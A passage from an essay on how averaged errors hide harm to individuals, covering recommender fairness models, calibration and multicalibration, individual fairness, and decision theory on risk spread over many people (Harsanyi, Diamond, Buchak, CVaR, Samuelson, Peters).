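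The upper limit requires very lopsided noise. Take 1,000 users, of whom 200 are in the minority. Suppose every minority user sends a signal that looks like a minority user's, and so do 200 of the 800 majority users. The recommender sees even odds and, if it resolves ties that way, shows minority content to all 400. Every minority user gets a match, but only 75% of the majority do. (Haupt borrows the mathematics from a model of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge corresponds to the recommender, and a conviction to minority content.)

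Haupt then considers symmetric error, where signals come in mirror-image pairs and a minority user is exactly as likely to send one signal as a majority user is to send its mirror image. Haupt's main theorem is that the share of users who see minority content is then at most α. The intuition is that a recommender shows what most people like when the signal is unclear. If a signal is strong enough to make it show minority content instead, the mirror-image signal must make it show majority content. Haupt tries to prove that the mirror image is common enough to keep the share who see minority content at or below α.

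The theorem is too strong as stated, because one step of the proof reverses an inequality. Suppose the signal is a label that is right for 90% of users of each type, so its errors are symmetric. Among 1,000 users, it correctly labels 180 of the 200 minority users and wrongly labels 80 of the 800 majority users as minority. The recommender should trust the label, since it is right for 180 of the 260 people it labels as minority. As a result, 26% of users see minority content although only 20% want it. The correct ceiling under symmetric error is 2α(1 − α), or 32% for a 20% minority.

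Under symmetric error, it is still true that minority users never get matches more often than majority users. If a minority user has a chance *a* of sending a signal that brings minority content, a majority user has the same chance of sending one of the mirror-image signals. Those signals all bring majority content, so the majority user's chance of a match is at least *a*.

The mistake carries over to Haupt's second theorem, which describes the match rates that symmetric error can produce. With a 20% minority, the theorem puts all possible pairs of rates in a triangle. Its corners are 100% for both types, 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority, and 87.5% for the majority and 50% for the minority. The 90% label gives both types a rate of 90%, which lies outside this triangle. The third corner should be 80% for both. Symmetric error can therefore hurt the two types equally or the minority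 more, but it cannot hurt the majority more.

### The Gaussian case

The main theorem's conclusion does hold when the errors are normally distributed, and this is the case that Haupt works out in most detail. Minority users send signals centred on 0 and majority users send signals centred on 1, both with standard deviation κ. The recommender shows minority content to everyone whose signal falls below the point where the two types are equally likely. Setting the two bell curves equal, after weighting them by the sizes of the groups, puts this boundary at

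½ + κ² ln(α/(1 − α))

When the groups are the same size, the logarithm is zero and the boundary is halfway between the types. When the minority is 20% of the total, the logarithm is about −1.39, so the boundary moves towards the minority, and it moves further as the noise grows.

| Noise (κ) | Boundary | Minority users with a match | Majority users with a match | Users who see minority content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
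| 0.25 | 0.413 | 95% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 62% | 95% | 16% |
| 1 | −0.886 | 19% | 97% | 6% |

(Some later formulas in Haupt's paper carry a stray factor of one half, which would raise the 62% to 74%.)

At a noise of 0.5, the recommender misjudges 76 of 200 minority users and 36 of 800 majority users. The measurement is equally accurate for both types, so the difference comes entirely from where the recommender puts the boundary. A boundary halfway between the types would misjudge 16% of each, or 32 minority users and 127 majority users. Compared with that boundary, the benevolent policy cuts total mistakes from 159 to 112 but more than doubles mistakes about minority users.

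Worse measurement can even help the majority. The majority's match rate falls to about 95.2% when the noise is around 0.6, then rises again as the recommender relies less on the signal and increasingly shows everyone majority content. A company that looked only at its typical user could conclude its measurement was improving when it was getting worse.

The model leaves out some things that would help the minority. Real recommenders usually show several items at once, which lets them hedge, and they can learn from a user's reaction to a bad recommendation or ask the user directly. All of these work by adding information about the individual.

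### A correct average with too narrow a prior

Haupt's recommender has the exact distribution of users' tastes. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) considers an AI with an inaccurate estimate of how much tastes vary. In the paper's model, users' preferences follow a normal distribution, and the AI starts with a prior for that distribution. A user can accept the AI's default output, make an effort to describe what they want, or do the job alone at a fixed loss of utility. A longer description gives the AI a less noisy signal, and the AI's output is a weighted average of the signal and the prior's mean.

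Censoring bias occurs when the AI's prior is too narrow, for instance because the developer filtered unusual views out of the training data. The AI then gives too little weight to what users tell it. Suppose preferences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a user's description has a standard deviation of 0.5. With an accurate prior, the AI gives the description a weight of 0.8, and a user who wants 3 gets 2.4 on average. If the prior's standard deviation is only 0.5, the weight drops to 0.5, the user gets 1.5 on average, and the expected squared error rises from 0.52 to 2.31. For a user with the more ordinary preference of 0.3, the expected squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.09 because noise in the description moves the output less. The outputs are still right on average across the population.

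Users in the full model can respond by describing their wishes more carefully, so unusual users bear part of the loss as extra work. Common users gain little, since most accept the default anyway. Castro and colleagues find that when everyone uses the AI, a prior somewhat wider than the real distribution can reduce the average loss, with most of the benefit going to unusual users. The users whose output ends up furthest from their own taste are between these two groups, just close enough to the average for the default to be worth accepting.

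An AI with a slightly wrong mean has almost the opposite effect on the average. If the default moves a little to one side, slightly less than half of users gain and the rest lose, so the average loss barely changes, much as it did when small errors were added to answers that were already two points too long. A developer who monitors average satisfaction could easily miss the shift, even though it affects everyone and always in the same direction. These results come from a model with one dimension of taste and users who understand the AI perfectly, so they show how the harm could arise, not how large it is in practice.

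### Calibration and group error rates

Whether an auditor notices these errors depends on which ones the fairness test averages together. The most common test is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% do repay. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues point out that a lender can pass this test by giving every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying. If half of the members have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance, a score of 70% for everyone is calibrated, but it is 20 points too low for the better borrowers and 20 points too high for the others.

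Aigner and Cain's risk-neutral employer passes the same calibration test in both groups, because workers with a predicted ability of 60 have an average ability of 60. Haupt's recommender also uses perfectly calibrated probabilities, yet it fails 38% of the minority. An auditor can at least check calibration. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proves that an auditor can use data to test some measures of overall calibration without assuming anything about how the data are distributed. A developer can fit a model on half of the data and check it on the other half.

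An auditor who knew who belonged to the minority would expose Haupt's recommender by comparing error rates between groups. But error rates can also cancel within a group. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, imagine a society divided equally into men and women and into blue and green people. A court that jails all blue men and green women, and no one else, has the same rate of wrongful imprisonment for men, women, blue people and green people. Kearns and others had earlier found similar effects in real datasets when they applied standard methods for equalising error rates.

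Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have a different objection to comparing error rates. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts were calibrated, meaning they matched how often it rained, and nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny. Yet the first city's mayor could complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore conclude that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. Earlier work had also proved that a predictor cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates, except in special cases.

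The comparison with rain forecasts is a weaker defence of unequal error rates when the model predicts people. A forecaster cannot know today which days next year will be sunny, but a user with minority tastes already has them and could often say so. In that case, the uncertainty results from what the company chose to collect. How much weight to give unequal error rates therefore depends partly on how easily the company could have asked.

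### Many overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and don't need names. They might include every group that a short decision tree can pick out from the available data. If such a tree can identify the good borrowers in the community above, a lender can no longer give them the community's average.

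Errors can still cancel inside the smallest groups in the collection, and in any group left out of it. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as the smallest group shrinks. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' first, crude bound, which they later improve, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the data needed by 64. Protecting every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions, because some of those groups would contain only one person.

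Multicalibration doesn't protect Haupt's minority even if its collection contains every group that the recommender can identify. Only the noisy signal distinguishes minority users from the others, and the recommender already uses it as well as possible. Multicalibration prevents a developer from overlooking patterns in the available data, but it cannot supply the additional data needed to identify these users more reliably.

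Newer versions cover more than the average. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) uses the example of a hospital that predicts how long patients will stay, how much the stays vary and how likely very long stays are. Checking these predictions would expose a model that gets the average right but understates the spread. But a model that correctly reports a wide spread can pass without identifying which patients will stay longest. The spread could also come from mixing different kinds of patient. If one kind always stays two days and another always stays ten, the pooled stays vary widely even though stays within each kind don't vary.

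### Why single individuals are hard to check

Suppose an assistant predicts that 1,000 users want a detail level of 5, and each user gives one rating. Half of the ratings are 3 and half are 7. Every user's wishes may change from day to day, sometimes towards 3 and sometimes towards 7, or half of the users may always want 3 and the other half always want 7. The ratings look the same in both cases, but in the second the assistant makes the same error for each user every time.

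Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, make the same point with rain. Either every day has a 50% chance of rain, or God decided in advance which half of the days would be wet, and nobody could tell from weather records which is true. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove more generally that if a forecaster that gives fixed predictions sometimes passes a test, there is another possible world in which it is badly wrong for practically everyone and passes at least as often. Collecting data on more people doesn't help, because the proof only requires that each person differ from all the others.

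The proof assumes that the data never contain the same case twice. This is an obstacle for a life insurer because each person dies only once. An assistant that serves the same user every day can overcome it by collecting repeated ratings, as in the television example, as long as the user's wishes don't change with the task.

Zhao and colleagues suggest randomizing predictions. If the forecaster randomly varies its prediction for a person, the prediction can be too high about as often as it is too low, even when nobody knows the right value. The error then changes from one prediction to the next instead of persisting, but the predictions have more variance. They tested the idea on crime data, where it reduced calibration errors for protected groups that the forecaster didn't know about in advance. It also reduced a bank's losses in a simulation where customers exploited the bank's mistakes.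 Someone who applies for one mortgage gains very little, because only one random prediction affects them.

Since data don't settle individual predictions, equally good models can disagree about the same person. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. That estimate presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, and another reasonable comparison group could have given a different number. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) studied nine credit datasets and found that adjusting a model's calibration after training leaves room to change individual decisions while passing standard aggregate audits.

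Roth and colleagues have a partial remedy. Suppose one model gives 1,000 people a 70% chance of repaying, another gives the same people 40%, and 45% of them actually repay. The first model's predictions are 25 points too high for this group, so lowering them by that much makes it more accurate. Repeating this wherever the two models differ must eventually bring them into close agreement about almost everyone, because every correction reduces the squared error of one of them. Roth and colleagues note that this guarantees agreement but not truth. They also discuss an imaginary man called Kasey, who is among the 1% on whom the models still differ. They argue that there are few enough people like him that an institution can send his case to human experts or use whichever prediction favours him. That is a sensible policy, but it depends on someone having built a second model that disagrees. If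 both models make the same mistake about a person, the procedure will never detect it.

### Fairness between individuals

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) avoid group averages by requiring a system to treat similar people similarly. A metric measures how far apart any two people are for the task at hand. The system assigns each person a lottery over possible outcomes, and two people's lotteries may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of an offer, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

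The rule constrains chances rather than results, so two identical applicants can each have a 50% chance of a loan and only one of them gets it. A system that treats everyone identically also satisfies the rule. For example, an assistant that gives everyone a detail level of 5 passes, although that is 3 points too low for users who want 8 and 3 points too high for those who want 2. Dwork and colleagues rely on the system's own objective to rule out such useless solutions, and that objective is usually an average.

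The rule also needs a trustworthy metric, which Dwork and colleagues admit is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it in many cases. For a human model, the metric would have to show which users want similar things, which is what the system is meant to estimate. If the company builds the metric from the same clicks, two users who click alike but want different things will count as similar.

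Experts might instead judge the similarity of a sample of pairs. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, note that no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, because the metric could be anything for the pairs that the experts didn't see. Their weaker rule requires the average difference in treatment within each large, identifiable set of pairs to be no more than the average distance plus a small tolerance. The rule ignores the sign of each difference, so positive and negative differences can't cancel, but the average can still be small if a few pairs are treated very unequally and many are treated equally. If the average distance and the tolerance add up to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, the rule ensures that at least 80% of the pairs in the set exceed their permitted difference by no more than 0.1, but it doesn't determine which pairs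 make up the other 20%.

Kearns and colleagues come closest to a standard for each person. They observe that people face many decisions over time, such as a series of targeted advertisements or applications to several schools. They calculate each person's error rate across these decisions and require the rates to be nearly equal for everyone. Under this rule, the blue men and green women could no longer bear all the mistakes. A system can still pass by being equally bad for everyone. For example, tossing a coin for every decision always passes, with an error rate of 50%, so their algorithm looks for the most accurate system among those that pass.

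The remaining cancellation happens within one person's life. If a system makes 20 decisions about each of two people and gets one wrong for each, both have an error rate of 5%. But one person might be shown an irrelevant advertisement while the other is wrongly refused a mortgage. Weighting the tasks by importance would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and the two people may care about different things.

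Checking the rule requires correct answers for the same people on many tasks, which few organisations have. Even with those answers, the guarantee may fail for a small fraction of people outside the original sample, and nobody can tell from it who those people are.

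## Decision theory on risks spread over many people

If nobody can tell in advance whom a model will misjudge, every user holds something like a lottery ticket. In his 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson described how a lottery owner who has sold every ticket faces no risk, while every buyer still does. A company whose system makes offsetting errors is in much the same position as the owner, because its total hardly changes even though individual users gain or lose.

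Three policies for 1,000 people make the difference precise:

- Policy A changes nothing.
- Policy B tosses a fair coin for each person, who gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails.
- Policy C tosses one fair coin for everybody. All 1,000 people gain 10 on heads and lose 10 on tails.

All three policies average zero. Under B, the total typically ends up about 316 away from zero, or 0.3 per person. Under C, where the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the total is either 10,000 or −10,000. But each person has the same even chance of +10 or −10 under both B and C.

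### Harsanyi's theorem

Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The economist John Harsanyi extended this from one person's choices to a whole society's in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Mongin (1994) gives a compact statement of the theorem. Suppose every individual maximizes expected utility, and so does an impartial observer who judges for society. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, a condition called Pareto indifference. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

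*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*

Policies B and C show where the sum comes from. Take only two people, Ann and Bob, and write *W*(+,−) for the observer's utility when Ann gains and Bob loses. B makes four results equally likely, and C makes two. Ann and Bob each have the same odds under both policies, so both are indifferent, and the observer must be too:

¼[*W*(+,+) + *W*(+,−) + *W*(−,+) + *W*(−,−)] = ½[*W*(+,+) + *W*(−,−)]

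Rearranging gives

*W*(+,−) − *W*(−,−) = *W*(+,+) − *W*(−,+)

The left side is the value of turning Ann's loss into a gain when Bob loses, and the right side is the value of the same change when Bob gains. Since the two sides are equal, Bob's outcome doesn't affect how much Ann's matters, and the observer can add the value of Ann's outcome to the value of Bob's.

If the tens are units of utility, Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between A, B and C, which seems to support the cancellation defence. The result changes if the tens are pounds, and losing £10 lowers a person's utility by 11 units while gaining £10 raises it by only 9. Everyone then expects to lose 1 unit under B or C, and the observer counts an expected loss of 1,000 units even though the average change in money is zero. The theorem is an argument for adding up utilities, so it doesn't support adding up errors instead.

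Critics, led by the economist Amartya Sen, have questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up well-being. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose among lotteries, so they may reflect both how good an outcome is and how a person feels about risk. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by first ranking risk-free outcomes by the unweighted sum of people's well-being. They argue that if an observer can extend that ranking to lotteries while keeping the theorem's conditions, the theorem's sum is a weighted version of that sum.

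### Before or after the toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), Peter Diamond, another economist, argued against the assumption that the observer should maximize expected utility. If Ann and Bob want a single prize equally, giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. Tossing a coin for the prize has the same expected utility as either outcome, so an expected-utility observer cannot prefer the coin toss to handing the prize to Ann. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer, because it gives Bob a chance.

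Suppose a company replaces policy B with a list that names 500 users who will gain 10 and 500 who will lose 10. Harsanyi's sum is still zero, but the 500 who lose had no chance of avoiding the loss. Persistent errors in human models are often more like this list than like policy B's coin flips. Even before Haupt's recommender has measured anything, a user with minority tastes is more likely than others to lose.

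Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, answers Diamond by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome. Winning a prize by lot and receiving it by decree then count as different social states, so the observer can prefer the lottery without violating expected utility theory. The reply works, but if descriptions can include anything people care about, the theorem rules out much less than it first seemed to.

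Diamond's objection does not distinguish between A, B and C, since each treats all 1,000 people alike before the toss. To distinguish between them, an observer has to decide whether to judge *ex ante*, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by how they fare afterwards. If the tens are utilities, everyone's prospect is worth zero under all three policies, so an ex ante judge who simply averages each person's outcomes ranks the policies equally.

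People who judge policies by their results can still rank these three differently. If inequality is the only concern, B comes last because it is practically certain to leave about 500 winners and 500 losers, 20 points apart. C ties with A because it leaves everyone equal however the coin lands. A prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, might count a loss of 10 as −12 and a gain of 10 as +8. B and C then both have an expected score of −2 per person, behind A. But if the prioritarian applies the extra weight to each person's average prospect instead of the final result, all three policies tie again. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) compare both versions with utilitarianism and ordinary cost-benefit analysis as ways of valuing reductions in the risk of death.

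These disputes stem from an older complaint against utilitarianism, that it ignores the separateness of persons. When Ann risks 10 of her own to gain 10, any gain or loss is hers. But if she loses her coin flip under policy B, Bob's gain doesn't compensate her. Someone judging the policy ex ante can correctly reply that Ann had a fair coin of her own and nobody sacrificed her for Bob, but she didn't choose to take the gamble.

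Contractualists, who ask whether a policy can be justified to each person it affects, divide in the same way. Suppose heads brought a gain of 11 instead of 10, so everyone could expect to gain 0.5 from policy B. An ex ante contractualist says that nobody has grounds to object. An ex post contractualist answers that about 500 people will lose 10, and that their complaint is just as strong even though nobody can yet identify them. But the winners would have a complaint against policy A, under which they would miss a gain of 11. To reject B, the ex post view therefore needs to give a loser's complaint more weight than a winner's of the same size. It also favours C over B in one respect, because C has an even chance of leaving nobody with a complaint and B has almost no chance.

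### Catastrophe avoidance

Many people have the opposite instinct about C, which can ruin everyone at once. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that this instinct conflicts with the wish to share risks equally. Suppose Ann and Bob face independent risks of death that add up to 100%. If Ann bears all the risk, exactly one person dies. If each has a 50% risk, there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one person does and a 25% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is one in either case, but sharing the risk equally makes the actual number uncertain. Anyone who prefers the equal split, and who judges results only by the number of deaths, must therefore prefer that gamble to one certain death.

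A later technical note, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, reported how people responded to a related choice. One option was the certain death of one unidentified member of a population of *N*, and the other was an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each member. In a large population, the independent risks leave a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Most respondents showed an aversion to catastrophe. Every individual's risk is 1/*N* under both options, so individual risk cannot justify this preference.

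*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney's proof requires independent risks, which real disasters rarely involve. It also works out when greater equality and greater correlation together make a disaster worse. B and C share the risk equally and differ only in correlation. A catastrophe-averse planner therefore ranks A first, B close behind and C far below.

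A planner who follows this ranking can override everybody's wishes. Suppose the planner charges each person 0.1 to turn C into B. Each person still has an even chance of +10 or −10, but now minus 0.1, so all 1,000 are worse off by their own odds. The best defence of the planner is that −10 may not be the whole loss when everyone loses together, since nobody is left to lend money or help with repairs. In that case the numbers for C understated the loss, and people would pay for B out of self-interest.

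### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks expected utility theory leaves out how much weight to put on the worse possibilities, which people may reasonably care about. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak uses the example of leaving a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 for a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's.

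Buchak's method, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), builds up the value from the bottom. The start-up guarantees at least 1, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. A risk function *r* turns each of these chances into a weight:

REU = 1 + *r*(0.8) × 3 + *r*(0.3) × 2 + *r*(0.01) × 1

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the start-up is worth only 3.10, and a cautious person should keep the job. Squaring the chance of reaching a level gives the chance that two independent runs both reach it, so the REU in this case is the average result of running the gamble twice and keeping the worse outcome.

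One person's gamble under policy B guarantees −10, with an even chance of 20 more:

−10 + (0.5)² × 20 = −5

A company that applies the same formula to B's total gets a very different answer. The total is approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 316. The worse of two draws from a normal distribution is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations below the mean, so the company values B at −178, or −0.18 per person. C's total is equally likely to be −10,000 or 10,000, so the formula gives −5,000, or −5 per person. The company and the individuals therefore both value C at −5 per person, but the individuals also value B at −5 each, while the company values it at close to zero.

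The company and its users can share the same risk function and agree on every probability, yet still disagree about B. Each user would give up as much as 5 to avoid it, or 5,000 altogether, while the company would give up at most 178. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes the general problem in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021). A self-driving car can make decisions as a single driver would, or its designers can choose the driving style that works best across all the cars. Thoma argues that the choice of perspective matters whenever there is risk, even if the cars never affect each other. A summary of Thoma's work from the Global Priorities Institute adds that people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently, which is irrational under expected utility theory, but that the theory doesn't determine which attitude should change.

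Buchak thinks that someone choosing on another person's behalf should take the safer option unless that person is known to be willing to take the risk. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. On Buchak's view, a person may choose either for their own shoulder but should choose ice for the acquaintance, even after learning that most people would choose heat. Majority preference is a reasonable guide in matters of taste, such as buying ice cream for a stranger.

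Under this rule, a system that doesn't know its users' attitudes to risk should judge how bad B is for each of them roughly as a cautious person would. Caution is also common. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) cite lottery experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse and 13% to 29% were neutral. Clatterbuck et al. are less sure than Buchak that a system should always defer to its user. If a financial adviser secretly gambles with a client's pension and wins, the client has lost something only if they value caution for its own sake, and not just as a way of getting money.

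The same formula can rank distributions among people if the share of the population that reaches a level replaces the chance of reaching it. Policy B's usual result, with half the people at +10 and half at −10, then scores −5. Buchak argues for such a rule by imagining people who choose a policy without knowing who they will be, and who all have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak answers the complaint about separateness by letting people take bigger risks with their own lives but requiring the more cautious attitude for trade-offs between people. This distinction also fits an experiment by Erik Nord, in which people gave the interests of the worst-off about five times the weight of the best-off's but were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

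### Objections to Buchak

Part of the case for REU comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility, but REU allows both. For example, suppose that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and that the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The certain $1 million then has a value of 1, compared with 0.990 for the gamble, and the 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.020, compared with 0.012 for the 11% chance of $1 million.

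In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak responds to an objection to this argument from Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg. They argued that money is itself a gamble, since a million dollars may lead to a happy life or a miserable one. When they added a realistic spread of utility around each sum, no risk function of the form *p*ˣ reproduced the usual choices. Buchak replies that the spread should be lopsided, because wealth mainly makes very bad lives rarer, and shows that the usual choices can then be reproduced for a wider range of spreads. People answering a thought experiment may in any case treat each sum as having a fixed utility.

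James Joyce's rival explanation is that people irrationally overweight losses and let the wording of a problem decide what counts as a loss. Buchak accepts this is true of some people. In a small study of choices about health, 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those 14 explained both choices. Of the seven, two gave reasons that fitted Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fitted Joyce's, and three gave a mix.

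A more damaging objection concerns policies with uncertain results, such as B and C. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that Buchak's method can recommend choices that everyone rejects. For example, suppose *r*(*p*) = *p*², option P gives Ann 3 and Bob 10.1 for certain, and option Q gives Ann a coin toss between 10 and 0 and Bob a certain 10. Ann values the toss at 2.5, so she prefers P, and so does Bob. But someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob values P at about 4.8 and Q at about 5.6, and so chooses Q.

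The paper's other objection is that the method can choose a policy that is sure to produce a worse distribution. Suppose P now gives everybody 3 on heads and 10.1 on tails, while Q gives half the people 10 and half 0 on heads, and everybody 10 on tails. Buchak's rule for distributions scores Q lower than P on both heads (2.5 against 3) and tails (10 against 10.1). But the odds from behind the veil are the same as in the previous example, so the method again chooses Q. Buchak's 2017 argument covers only distributions whose results are certain, so a defender could refuse to extend it. REU could then be used to evaluate each person's gamble, but there would be no settled way to combine the evaluations.

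### The tail of states and the tail of people

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a blunter way to emphasize bad outcomes. It averages the outcomes in a chosen worst fraction, such as the worst 5%. It is a rank-dependent rule like Buchak's, with a risk function that, for the worst 5%, stays at zero up to *p* = 0.95 and then rises in a straight line to 1. CVaR equals the ordinary average when the fraction is 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as the fraction shrinks towards zero.

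"The worst 5%" can refer to possible outcomes or to people. A finance department would look at the worst 5% of possible totals, while an advocate for users would look at the worst-off 5% of people within each outcome.

| 5% CVaR, per person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of possible totals | 0 | −0.65 | −10 |
| Worst 5% of one person's possible outcomes | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Worst-off 5% of people, averaged over the tosses | 0 | −10 | 0 |

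B and C swap places between the top and bottom rows. Under B, the total is never far from zero, but 50 people always lose 10. Under C, everyone loses 10 on a bad toss, but the worst-off 5% do as well as everyone else, so their result averages zero. A developer who reports controlling "the tail" should say whether that means the worst totals or the worst-off people, because lowering the risk of a bad total does not by itself help the people who lose when the total is ordinary.

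How much the worst-off people lose also depends on the period measured. If policy B runs for 100 days with new coin tosses each day, each person's gains and losses partly cancel, and the worst-off 5% lose an average of about 2.1 a day. If the company tosses each coin once and applies the result every day, the worst-off 5% lose 10 a day. A CVaR calculated from a single day's results would be −10 in both cases.

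CVaR has two limitations even when it is computed over the correct tail. It leaves out gains and losses among the other 95% of people unless they fall into the tail. It also averages losses within the tail, so if one of the 50 worst-off people loses 500 and the other 49 lose nothing, the CVaR is −10, the same as when all 50 lose 10. Another approach is to penalize harm to each individual directly.

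### Samuelson's colleague

Repetition seems to solve the problem, since gains and losses from independent risks tend to cancel within one person's life. Samuelson offered some lunch companions a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused, because losing $100 would hurt more than winning $200 would please, but offered to accept 100 such bets. The chance of losing money overall on 100 bets is less than one in 2,000.

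Samuelson proved that this is a mistake for an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 bets, the colleague would rather skip the last one however the others went, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. The very small chance of losing does not justify taking the series, because the possible loss has grown to $10,000.

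The condition about wealth is essential, because if winning made the colleague willing to take further bets, a long series might be worthwhile even though a single bet was not. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting such a series can be consistent with expected utility. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) examines the question for people who mind a given bet less as they grow richer.

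REU fits the colleague's instinct even without this exception. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and dollars as utility, one bet is worth −$25, two are worth −$12.50, three about $9 and 100 about $4,155. (Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) gives $4,004.56 for 100 bets, which is slightly too low but doesn't affect the argument.) As the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches the ordinary expected value of $50.

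Thoma argues that this apparent success counts against REU. People face risky choices all their lives, from investments to whether a new restaurant will be any good. Someone who plans for a whole life and sticks to the plan should therefore treat nearly every small gamble as an expected-utility maximizer would. REU can justify everyday caution only if people consider each choice in isolation, and Thoma sees no good reason to do so. Buchak agrees that decision theory is ultimately about the complete problem a person faces. Someone who uses REU needs to know more about how a gamble fits into everything else before deciding, which Buchak considers an advantage because the extra facts matter.

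The objection partly helps systems that act for people. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an investor who makes the safe choice every time and reaches retirement with far less than a mixed portfolio would have paid. An assistant that copied the investor's caution in every small decision would serve the investor badly. But the argument requires all the gambles to belong to one person. The colleague would have received the total of 100 bets, whereas no user under policy B receives the total of 1,000 tosses, so the users still have the same reason for caution.

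### When gains and losses compound

Even within one life, repeating gambles helps only if their gains and losses add rather than multiply. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) and related work, the physicist Ole Peters considers gambles that multiply a person's wealth. In the best-known example, heads raises wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The average result of a round is ½(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a person who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round.

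After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting wealth. They average 1.1025, yet three people in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but the median person has about 0.5% of their starting wealth, and 86% of people have less than they started with.

Physicists call a process ergodic when the average over many people equals the average over a long time for one person. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) proposes judging gambles by how fast wealth grows over time, without a utility function. In slides for a lecture, *Time, for a change* (2012), Peters labelled the average over people "Relevant to the collective(?)". The question mark is justified because more than half of the expected wealth after 100 rounds comes from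 people who get at least 71 heads, and only about one person in 60,000 does. A group of 1,000 would usually include nobody that lucky, and its average wealth would fall far short of the expected 131 times the starting amount.

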